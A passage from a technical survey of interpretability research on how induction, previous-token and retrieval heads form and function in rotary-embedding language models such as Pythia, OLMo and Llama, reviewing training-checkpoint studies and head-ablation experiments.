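Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuits for several tasks through these checkpoints in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Two of the tasks depend on induction heads, the name-identification task and one that asks for a plausible end date, such as a year after 1732 for a war that began in 1732. At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then added up the induction scores of the heads in it.

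In most of the models, whatever their size, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The ability to give plausible end dates followed immediately. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster, and the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned name identification more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

The figure of 2 billion tokens partly reflects the spacing of the checkpoints. Step 512 comes after 1.07 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint, step 1,000, comes after 2.1 billion. Heads that formed between these checkpoints would first appear at 2.1 billion, so models of different sizes could form them several hundred steps apart without the checkpoints showing it. The method may also miss early induction heads, because it counts only heads in a task's circuit, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found before a model can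 do the task generally mean little.

### The rotational signature

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Hengyu Li also measures individual heads at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. One measure, D, describes how rotational a head's QK matrix is. Another, which we call the phase share, is the fraction of a head's rotary weights in the sine terms, which distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. Random weights have a phase share of 0.5.

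The table combines Li's measurements with the timing of name-mover heads, which copy the chosen name into the prediction, from Tigges and colleagues.

| Training step | Tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 256 | 0 to 0.5 billion | The previous-token score is about 0.01, and every head's QK matrix is as rotational as a random one. |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | The previous-token score reaches 0.37 in both models. |
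| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | The previous-token score reaches 0.95. |
| About 500 to 2,000 | 1 to 4 billion | Induction, in-context learning and K-composition appear. |
| About 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 8 billion | Name-mover heads appear. |
| About 2,000 to 143,000 | 4 to 300 billion | Most heads become less rotational, while the previous-token heads stay as they were. |

Previous-token attention rises first, and induction and K-composition follow within the same short period. Most heads become less rotational only after that, so the trained previous-token heads stand out mainly because they kept the rotational structure that all heads had at the start.

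By phase share, the future previous-token head ranked in the bottom 4% of its model's heads at step 512 and in the top 10% by step 1,000. Li concludes that the signature and the behaviour appear together at this resolution. Taken at face value, the behaviour came slightly earlier, since the head's previous-token score was already 0.37 at step 512. But early ranks aren't very informative. All heads start at a phase share of 0.5, and the previous-token head reaches only 0.578 by the end of training, so small differences can change a head's rank a lot.

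### Predicting which head will do the job

Before the circuit forms, neither measure identifies the head that will attend to the previous token. Li preregistered this question and reports a negative result. In both models, the head with the highest phase share at step 512 is not the one that becomes the previous-token head. This also rules out one explanation of the trained weights, that some heads become previous-token heads because they happen to start out more rotational than others.

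K-composition rose early in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model. In Pythia it stayed at its baseline until the circuit began to form, though other measurements might change earlier.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, another single-author preprint, reports an early sign in the heads' outputs instead of their weights. Xu ran 2,000 synthetic sequences of the form A B ... A through three rotary models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. For each head, Xu took its output at the second A and calculated the effective number of directions in which that output varied across the sequences:

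PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

The σ_i are the singular values of the matrix of outputs. PR is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line, and larger if they spread over many directions. An induction head should have a high PR, because it copies a different B in each sequence.

In every final induction head that Xu sampled, PR was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head first passed a test for induction. This is weak evidence that elevated PR predicts which heads will become induction heads. A rise at the same checkpoint isn't a prediction, and Xu's list of Pythia checkpoints has none between steps 512 and 3,000, so it skips the whole period in which the circuit forms. Xu also sampled only heads that eventually became induction heads, so the result can't show whether PR stays low in other heads, as it must to be a useful predictor.

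### What sets the timing

The time at which induction heads appear is much easier to predict than their location. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 29 GPT-2-style models and six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before the prefix-matching score starts to climb, B is the number of sequences per batch, and C is the number of tokens per sequence. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This estimate is earlier than Tigges and colleagues' figure of 2 billion tokens because it marks the start of the rise. It also fits Li's data well, since previous-token attention in Pythia began to grow between steps 256 and 512.

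The number of tokens before induction heads appear therefore depends on batch size and sequence length. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each step uses twice as many. Doubling the sequence length reduces the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. In one set of GPT-2-style models, the rise began after about 20,000 steps and 21 million tokens with batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens. With batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it began after about 810 steps and 430 million tokens.

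Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia models of all sizes learn common tasks at similar times because they train on the same data, so each task is equally frequent for all of them. But the models also share a batch size and a sequence length, and Aoyama and colleagues show that changing either one changes when induction heads form. These shared settings could therefore also contribute to the similar timing.

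The researchers found no effect of model size. The estimate is fairly precise, but its 95% confidence interval is still consistent with a model 100 times larger forming induction heads up to 1.8 times earlier or later. The formula also fits less closely than the paper's headline correlation of 0.986 suggests, because that correlation compares predicted and observed token counts, which are both step counts multiplied by the same B and C. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the number of steps, which is still good.

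Random seeds made little difference to the starting point. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size and sequence length, using three seeds for each, and the standard deviation of the starting point across seeds was between about 2% and 16%. These were all GPT-2-style models, so the result doesn't show how much a rotary model would vary. It also doesn't show whether the same heads would take on the same roles with a different seed.

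### The amount of repetition in the data

The training data determine whether induction heads form at all, and batch size and sequence length determine when. Aoyama and colleagues describe the data by frequency (the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence) and reliability (the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before). In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

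The researchers generated training data with different values of frequency and reliability and trained 60 two-layer models on sequences of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed when reliability was 0.3 or more. They did not form at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although the data contained just as many repeated pairs as when the two values were swapped.

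In natural text, raising the share of passages with repeated pairs made the prefix-matching score climb faster but did not significantly change when the climb began. Sequences of 16 tokens or fewer prevented induction heads from forming, probably because they contain so few repeated pairs.

None of this depends on how the model represents position, and RoPE doesn't seem to change the timing much. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their formula to the six GPT-2-style settings alone. With Pythia's batch size and sequence length, that version gives about 330 steps, and Li's measurements place the start of the rise between steps 256 and 512. But the fit is off by about a third on some of its own data points, and Pythia's settings lie outside the range it was fitted to. So a delay like the one in Li's small models, where induction took 1.6 times as long to form with RoPE as with learned absolute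 embeddings, could easily go unnoticed.

### Heads that change roles

Some of Pythia's heads lose their initial roles later in training. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", lost this ability late in training just as a third head gained it. The model's performance and its overall method for identifying names stayed stable.

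Xu reports similar turnover in induction heads, though the examples above are not induction heads. About two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit had passed the test within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. If both figures describe the same checkpoints, the early circuit was about 1.7 times as large as the final one, and roughly 60% of the early circuit's heads later dropped out.

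Many heads in these models eventually become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. By Xu's count, Pythia 1B had 14 sinks among its 128 heads at step 3,000 and 74 at the end of training. The induction circuit therefore forms well before most of the sinks. When Xu removed groups of former induction heads, those that had become sinks no longer mattered for induction, but those that had become duplicate-token heads still did.

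Xu explains this by saying that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one step of induction. It is a step in Q-composition but not in the standard K-composition circuit, so the result is a hint that rotary models may use pointers as well as records of the previous token. It is only a hint because a head that no longer passes the test may still do some induction.

### Other rotary models

OLMo 1B doesn't fit the timing found in Pythia. Xu dates its induction circuit to 23 billion tokens, after checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. But OLMo 1B trained with about 2.1 million tokens per step, like Pythia, so the formula of Aoyama and colleagues would put the start of the rise before 1 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo models out of their study because they expected the induction heads to have formed before the first checkpoint.

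The disagreement may come from Xu's test, which counts a head as part of the induction circuit only if it attends to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token. Weaker induction heads could have been present much earlier. Alternatively, OLMo 1B may really have formed induction heads late because of its training data or learning rate, which the formula does not include. Measuring the ordinary prefix-matching score at the early OLMo checkpoints would help decide between these explanations.

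OLMoE's first published checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when the induction circuit is already present, so its checkpoints can't show the onset. Pythia is therefore the only one of these rotary families with checkpoints early enough to show the circuit forming. Because Pythia models are only partly rotated, their checkpoints can't show whether full rotation delays induction.

Isolating the effect of RoPE would require two language models that differ only in their position scheme, with frequent checkpoints between about 0.3 and 5 billion tokens. Pythia and the GPT-2-style models also differ in data and batch size. Barbero and colleagues' models with and without rotation were otherwise identical, but there is no record of which heads formed in them or when.

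## Removing previous-token and induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and Llama

If induction depends on previous-token heads, removing them should stop a model from continuing repeated patterns, even with its induction heads in place. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested this in three rotary models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Both this paper and its companion study of when these circuits form are single-author preprints.

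### One repeated pair in 256 tokens

Xu again used 2,000 sequences of the form A B ... A, each 256 tokens long. A and B are random tokens, and the rest are filler. The model is correct if it ranks B above every other token in its vocabulary.

Xu removed heads by setting their output to zero. The previous-token group contains the heads that attend to the previous token at least 100 times as strongly as to a typical other token. The induction group contains the heads that attend to the token after the earlier A at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other token. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

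| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 previous-token | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 induction | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 previous-token | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 induction | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 previous-token | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| OLMoE | 4 induction | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

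Both kinds of removal eliminate nearly all the correct answers, but the baselines correspond to only 81, 20 and 96 correct sequences out of 2,000. Even a fall from 20 to 0 is too large to be chance, since Xu used the same sequences before and after. But the intact models fail on at least 95% of the sequences, so those sequences can't show any damage. Where a model does succeed, B may only just have beaten the other candidates, so a small loss of signal could change the answer. Accuracy could therefore fall to zero while some induction remains.

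The low baselines are due more to the task than to the models. Pythia-410m gets only 3.7% on Xu's task, but in Hengyu Li's experiment it gave the correct token a typical probability of 59% on repeated random tokens. A repeated block has many matching tokens in a row, so the model soon has evidence that the text is repeating. Xu's sequences don't provide this evidence, because only the last token matches.

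The random controls raise further doubts. Removing random heads more than doubled accuracy in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, it eliminated 73% of the correct answers, compared with 94% for removing the previous-token heads. The control figures are identical for the previous-token and induction groups, although the previous-token groups are two to three times as large and mostly in earlier layers. Xu probably reused the controls from the induction experiment. If so, it's unclear how much damage removing eight or nine other early heads would do.

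Xu repeated the control for a larger set of induction heads, with nine random draws per model. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent cause. Olsson and colleagues saw a milder effect in small models, where removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They suggest that when ordinary prediction gets worse, induction has more tokens left to predict. In Xu's task, removing a head that promotes a competing token could similarly lead the model to predict B instead.

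Pythia 1B provides the clearest evidence that previous-token heads matter, because its group of eight previous-token heads shares no heads with its induction group. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE the two groups overlap, so removing the previous-token heads also removes some induction heads.

The results for induction heads have better support. In OLMoE, Xu also tested ordinary web text at positions where the next token had already appeared. Removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy there 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did. In Pythia-410m, Xu's attention test identified previous-token head 5.2 and induction heads 8.6 and 11.14, all of which Li had also identified. Removing 11.14 alone halved accuracy on the synthetic task, and removing all 11 heads above the induction threshold reduced it to zero.

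### Which path the information takes

Removing a whole previous-token head doesn't show whether its output reaches the induction heads through their keys, queries or values, and neither does Li's removal of the rotary phase from head 5.2.

In this task, the tokens before the two A's are unrelated, so knowing which token came before the second A doesn't help to find B. This makes it less likely that the heads contribute by adding that information to the query, but removing them could still disturb the query in other ways.

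A more specific test would save the intact model's attention weights and reuse them after removing the previous-token heads. If these heads matter only because they affect where later heads attend, removing them should then do little harm. Olsson and colleagues froze attention patterns this way in small models to measure each head's direct contribution to the prediction. A further step would be to subtract the previous-token heads' output only from the vectors that the induction heads turn into keys, which would separate the effect on keys from the effect on queries.

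Xu's experiment does neither, but it supports the claim that induction needs previous-token heads. The evidence that the output of these heads enters through the induction heads' keys comes mainly from the composition scores in Pythia-410m. Kamath and colleagues did intervene on keys alone, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they removed features instead of a head's output.

### Few-shot learning in Llama 3 and InternLM2

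With larger models, researchers can test induction heads on tasks with much higher baselines. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead used "in-context learning" to mean the fall in prediction error over the course of a text.

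Crosbie and Shutova used Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has a similar architecture and 2,304 heads. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output over other text. This disturbs the model less than setting the output to zero, because the average keeps any constant part that later layers rely on. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

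In one task, the model must label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it consists of a repeated pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, it must label a fruit followed by an animal "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". A harder version has four kinds of word pair and four labels. Prompts with two labels contain 10 examples, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Prompts with four labels contain 20 examples, and guessing would give 25%.

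| Model | Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B | Letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
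| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Removing about ten heads from Llama took away most of its advantage over guessing on the letter task, while removing ten random heads lowered its score by only about five points. This result is much stronger evidence than Xu's, because the intact models do well and the controls are consistent.

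Induction heads also matter for ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improve accuracy over none. On the task of classifying whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this improvement by 64% if they were induction heads and by 12% if they were random. Hate speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

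On the letter and word tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. This hurt performance about as much as removing the heads in Llama, and usually more in InternLM2. The heads are therefore useful because they attend to these tokens.

But simple induction can't solve these tasks, because a colon comes before every label in the prompts. A head that matches the final colon with earlier colons finds all the labels, whether right or wrong. To favour the right one, it also needs information about the example each label belongs to. Crosbie and Shutova describe this as a "fuzzy" version of induction. They selected the heads by attention score and note that they have no evidence of how those heads work internally.

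### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different kind of head, the function-vector head, which carries a representation of the task, such as "give the antonym". To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

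In a comparison of 12 models (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B), the top 2% of heads by induction score overlap little with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven of the models they don't overlap at all. But the two scores are related. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads have higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads did. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

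Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their findings disagree with earlier work. Some studies measured how much loss falls over a text instead of few-shot accuracy, some used small models, and none allowed for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Of these, only the overlap can explain Crosbie and Shutova's result, since they measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The induction heads they removed may have included some that also carry function vectors. Repeating their experiment without removing those heads would show whether the overlap explains the result.

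Differences between the tasks may account for the rest. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply it. Yin and Steinhardt include tasks such as antonyms, where the answer is usually not in the prompt and a head that only copies helps less.

Because the experiment spared the function-vector heads, it also spared the heads that do both jobs. The result therefore means that large models can do few-shot learning without their purest induction heads, but it doesn't show that attending to earlier matches is useless in the mixed heads. Induction heads still matter for in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' sense, which is the fall in loss over a text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that fall more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as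 models grew.

In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, long after induction heads. Many of these heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as they took on their new role. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads could form without it.

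### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for repeating a word and for translating it in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which all use rotary position embeddings. Token-level heads copy one token at a time, like the induction heads described so far, which is what repeating "windowpane" exactly requires. Concept-level heads copy a whole word or name, and are used for tasks that require its meaning, such as translation.

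To tell concept-level heads from token-level heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice, followed the first time by a name of several tokens. They took each head's output just before the name was due to reappear and inserted it at the same place in a prompt with a different first half. A concept-level head makes the name's *second* token more likely one step later, which suggests that it has passed on more than the next token. For token-level heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the next token.

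Token-level and concept-level heads attend to different tokens. Suppose a text contains "the windowpane", split into "the", "window", "p" and "ane", and "the" later appears again. At the second "the", token-level heads attend to "window", while concept-level heads attend to "ane", the end of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head and gave the model a list of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept-level heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. Removing token-level heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but not from translating. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either kind of head is enough for that. Results were similar in the other Llama model and OLMo-2, but removing token-level heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b.

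Removing the 32 strongest token-level heads from Llama-2-7b makes it paraphrase sentences that it would otherwise copy word for word. Llama-3-8b, given a Python loop to copy, writes a list comprehension instead. These are selected examples. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that was enough to cause paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether.

Concept-level heads may help explain why Yin and Steinhardt found so little effect from removing induction heads. Their induction score measures attention to the next token in random text, which mostly identifies token-level heads. Removing the heads with high scores could therefore leave many concept-level heads in place. In both Llama models, the strongest concept-level head is also the strongest function-vector head, so removing function-vector heads removes it too.

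Concept-level heads and function-vector heads still have different roles. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output of concept-level heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b answered with the word from the Spanish prompt, translated into Chinese. Moving the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but kept the word.

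### More than the previous token

Concept-level heads don't fit the simple circuit, in which each position stores the token just before it. The position of "ane" would store only "p". For a head to find "ane" from the second "the", the position of "ane" must also carry the information that "the" came before the whole word, three tokens back.

A rotary head that always attends three tokens back could provide this information, but only for words of three tokens. For words of any length, several previous-token heads in successive layers could each move the information one step further, or an earlier head could attend from the end of a word to whatever came before the word. Feucht and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. The second step of the circuit can still match a query to a record, but the record has to cover more than one token.

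Some heads that attend to the next token also need a record of more than the previous token. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scrambled a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* in three ways and gave the model each version three times in mixed order. All three versions contain the same tokens, so a record of only the previous token would match equally well in each. But after the first few repetitions, most of the heads attended mainly to the matching version.

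A record of the two preceding tokens could explain this preference but probably not the delay, since a two-token match should already work the second time a version appears. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the model learns from its prediction errors within the prompt. Their evidence comes from attention patterns for one phrase, and they didn't remove any heads.

The heads also differ when an unscrambled phrase repeats seven times. One head attends mostly to the latest copy, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. In the hand-built induction head, the slow rotary pairs give slightly higher scores to recent matches, so the head that attends mostly to the first copy must use another mechanism.

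### Models with a built-in copying module

Instead of removing induction heads, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models another way to copy and counted how many induction heads still formed. They added a module after the last layer that compares the current position's final vector with those of earlier positions, much as an attention head does. It converts the scores into weights and gives each token the total weight of the positions where it appears. The model's prediction combines this distribution with the ordinary one:

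p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy

The model sets λ separately at each position, so it can copy when that helps and otherwise predict as usual. It learns from the normal training loss when to copy, without examples marked for copying.

Godey and Artzi tested rotary models with 1.7 billion parameters on 64 random tokens repeated once, counting heads that gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the induction target. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads, while models with the module had 4. The models with the module copied better despite having fewer induction heads. With full attention, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. On 1,024 random tokens repeated once, well within its training length, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among all tokens.

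The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies. The result also suggests that many induction heads form because a model needs to copy, and that fewer form when something else does the copying. It does not show that induction heads can be removed from a trained model without harm, since these models had the module throughout training.

The module can find B by content only if the final vector at B's position shows that B came after A. It can therefore replace the induction head but not the previous-token step. Models with the module should keep their previous-token heads even as they lose induction heads, and counting both kinds of head would test this.

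## Retrieval heads and long-context copying

Language models also copy over much longer distances than most induction experiments cover, for example when a user asks for one fact from a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a small share of attention heads, which they called retrieval heads, does most of this copying. They studied models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all of which use RoPE.

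Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu and colleagues checked that the models couldn't answer from their training alone, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

### The retrieval score

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies while the model writes the answer:

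score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copies. A head copies a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token the model generates next.

Suppose the needle is "Ada hid the red key", the question is "What did Ada do?", and the model answers by repeating the needle. One head might behave like this:

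| Token the model writes | Token the head attends to most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | "Ada" in the needle | Yes |
| hid | "hid" in the needle | Yes |
| the | "the" elsewhere in the text | No |
| red | "the" in the needle | No |
| key | "key" in the needle | Yes |

The head copies three of five tokens, so its score is 0.6. When the model generates "red", the head attends to the wrong word in the right sentence.

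The score doesn't measure how strong the attention is. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the right token gets full credit if no other token gets more, while a head that puts 45% there and 50% on the start marker gets none. Unlike Olsson and colleagues' copying score for induction heads, the score also doesn't measure whether the head's output makes the token more likely, so showing that the heads matter requires removing them.

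### How many there are and what they do

For each model, Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed, while 45% to 73% never copied a needle token.

They then masked the highest-scoring heads and ran the test on new needles. Masking 50 of these heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. After losing its strongest retrieval heads, a model typically reproduced part of the needle, and after losing more it produced a fluent but false answer. While a model generated these false answers, its remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, much as an induction head does when it finds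 no match.

Outside this artificial test, masking the heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered the F1 score for answering questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. Masking also impaired step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, but barely affected answers the model gave directly from memory.

Later training mostly reuses the same retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on long texts, tuned for chat or converted into mixtures of experts, and found that the heads' scores in the base and derived models correlated above 0.8. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is uninformative because a head in Llama has no natural counterpart at the same position in Mistral. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports similar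 stability during long-context training. Of the 30 strongest retrieval heads, 24 remained in the top 30 through the first 20 billion tokens, and after that more than 93% remained from one checkpoint to the next.

### Comparison with induction heads

Wu and colleagues took the idea of looking for such heads partly from induction heads. The two definitions overlap but measure different things:

| | Induction head | Retrieval head |
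|---|---|---|
| What triggers attention | An earlier occurrence of the current token | A question, at least for the first token of the answer |
| What the head attends to | The token after the match | The token the model is about to write |
| Distance | Any, in principle; common tests use 24 to about 2,500 tokens | Up to 50,000 tokens in the original tests |
| Usual detection | Average attention to the target in repeated random tokens | How often the most-attended token is in the needle and is the next one written |

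Distance is the weakest distinction between retrieval heads and induction heads. The standard induction test uses short blocks, but the definition of an induction head doesn't require them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a block of 1,000 tokens, so each induction target is 999 positions back. Researchers have since tested which rotary frequencies retrieval heads use over long distances.

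The difference in triggers matters mainly at the start of an answer. Before the model writes "Ada", it hasn't copied anything, so a head has to use the question to find the needle. Once the model has written "Ada hid the", the current token is "the", which is followed by "red" in the needle. Since "red" is also the next token the model will write, an induction head and a retrieval head should both attend to "red" in the needle.

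A head that only does induction could therefore copy four of the five tokens in the example and score 0.8, far above the threshold of 0.1. With a longer needle, the missing first token would lower the score less. In practice a simple induction head would score lower, because "the" occurs many times in a long text and "Ada" also occurs in the question, followed by "do". A head that matches "hid the" instead of just "the" would avoid most of these false matches.

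A head that copies a passage by following it token by token can also continue repeated random tokens, so it could get a high induction score. A head that finds the needle only by its relevance to the question should get a low score, because random tokens contain no such cue.

### Evidence on overlap

The simplest check would be to score every head in one model for both induction and retrieval, then count how many pass both tests. The closest studies don't do this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, marked the ten strongest induction heads and the ten strongest retrieval heads on the same maps of three distilled DeepSeek R1 models. They were looking for a different group of heads, which overlapped little with either, and didn't report how many heads the induction and retrieval groups share. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) argues that retrieval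 heads should be closely related to induction heads when a model copies forwards, but it doesn't measure the relationship.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *RazorAttention*. To save memory, they let most heads keep only recent tokens and a few from the start of the text, so they needed to know which heads use distant tokens. They looked for these heads in rotary models by giving the models about 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. They then let the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest "echo" scores keep all tokens. Echo heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate-token heads do.

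Tang and colleagues call all these heads retrieval heads, although they never used a needle to find them. The selection still worked on the needle test. In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, accuracy depended on how many induction heads kept the full text, always together with the top 1% of echo heads:

| Share of induction heads kept | Needle accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.5% |
| 8% | 78.4% |
| 11% | 84.6% |
| 14% | 86.6% |
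| Unmodified model | 87.1% |

So a test with no questions and no meaningful text identifies nearly all the heads needed for needle retrieval. But counting 14% of heads as induction heads is generous. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more in only about 3% of heads. If Qwen is similar, many of the heads that raised accuracy when the share grew from 5% to 14% have modest induction scores, and some may retrieve mainly by another mechanism. The compressed heads also received one averaged token in place of all the tokens they dropped, which may have preserved some distant information.

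*Beyond Semantics* (2025) offers weaker causal evidence. It reports that removing heads with high induction scores often stopped models from retrieving one particular episode from a prompt, and removing random heads usually did less. On a related measure, the probability of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference was only about 0.004 percentage points.

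The size of the overlap also depends on how strictly one defines an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceed the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Even if all seven strict induction heads were among them, they would make up only 15%. If Llama 3.1 resembles Llama 3, the looser threshold of 0.3 would give about 30 induction heads, which could make up almost two thirds of the retrieval heads.

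Bayram argues that induction heads and retrieval heads need not be the same heads, since induction heads respond to repeated tokens while retrieval heads copy the information needed to answer a question. This argument is based on definitions, and the preprint doesn't test it. The available evidence fits a partial overlap, in which some heads find the relevant passage and others, including ordinary induction heads, help to continue copying it.

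### Whether retrieval heads depend on previous-token heads

There is direct evidence of this dependence for induction heads. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit in the small models of the replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. No comparable result seems to exist for retrieval heads, because the studies above mask the retrieval heads but not the heads that might supply their keys.

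*RazorAttention* doesn't settle the question either, because limiting a previous-token head to recent tokens doesn't harm it. Tang and colleagues found that keeping 1% of echo heads greatly improved retrieval in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, and they suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. Induction heads would depend on them in a Q-composition circuit, but not in the standard circuit. Echo heads may also help more simply, by linking words in the question to the same words in the needle.

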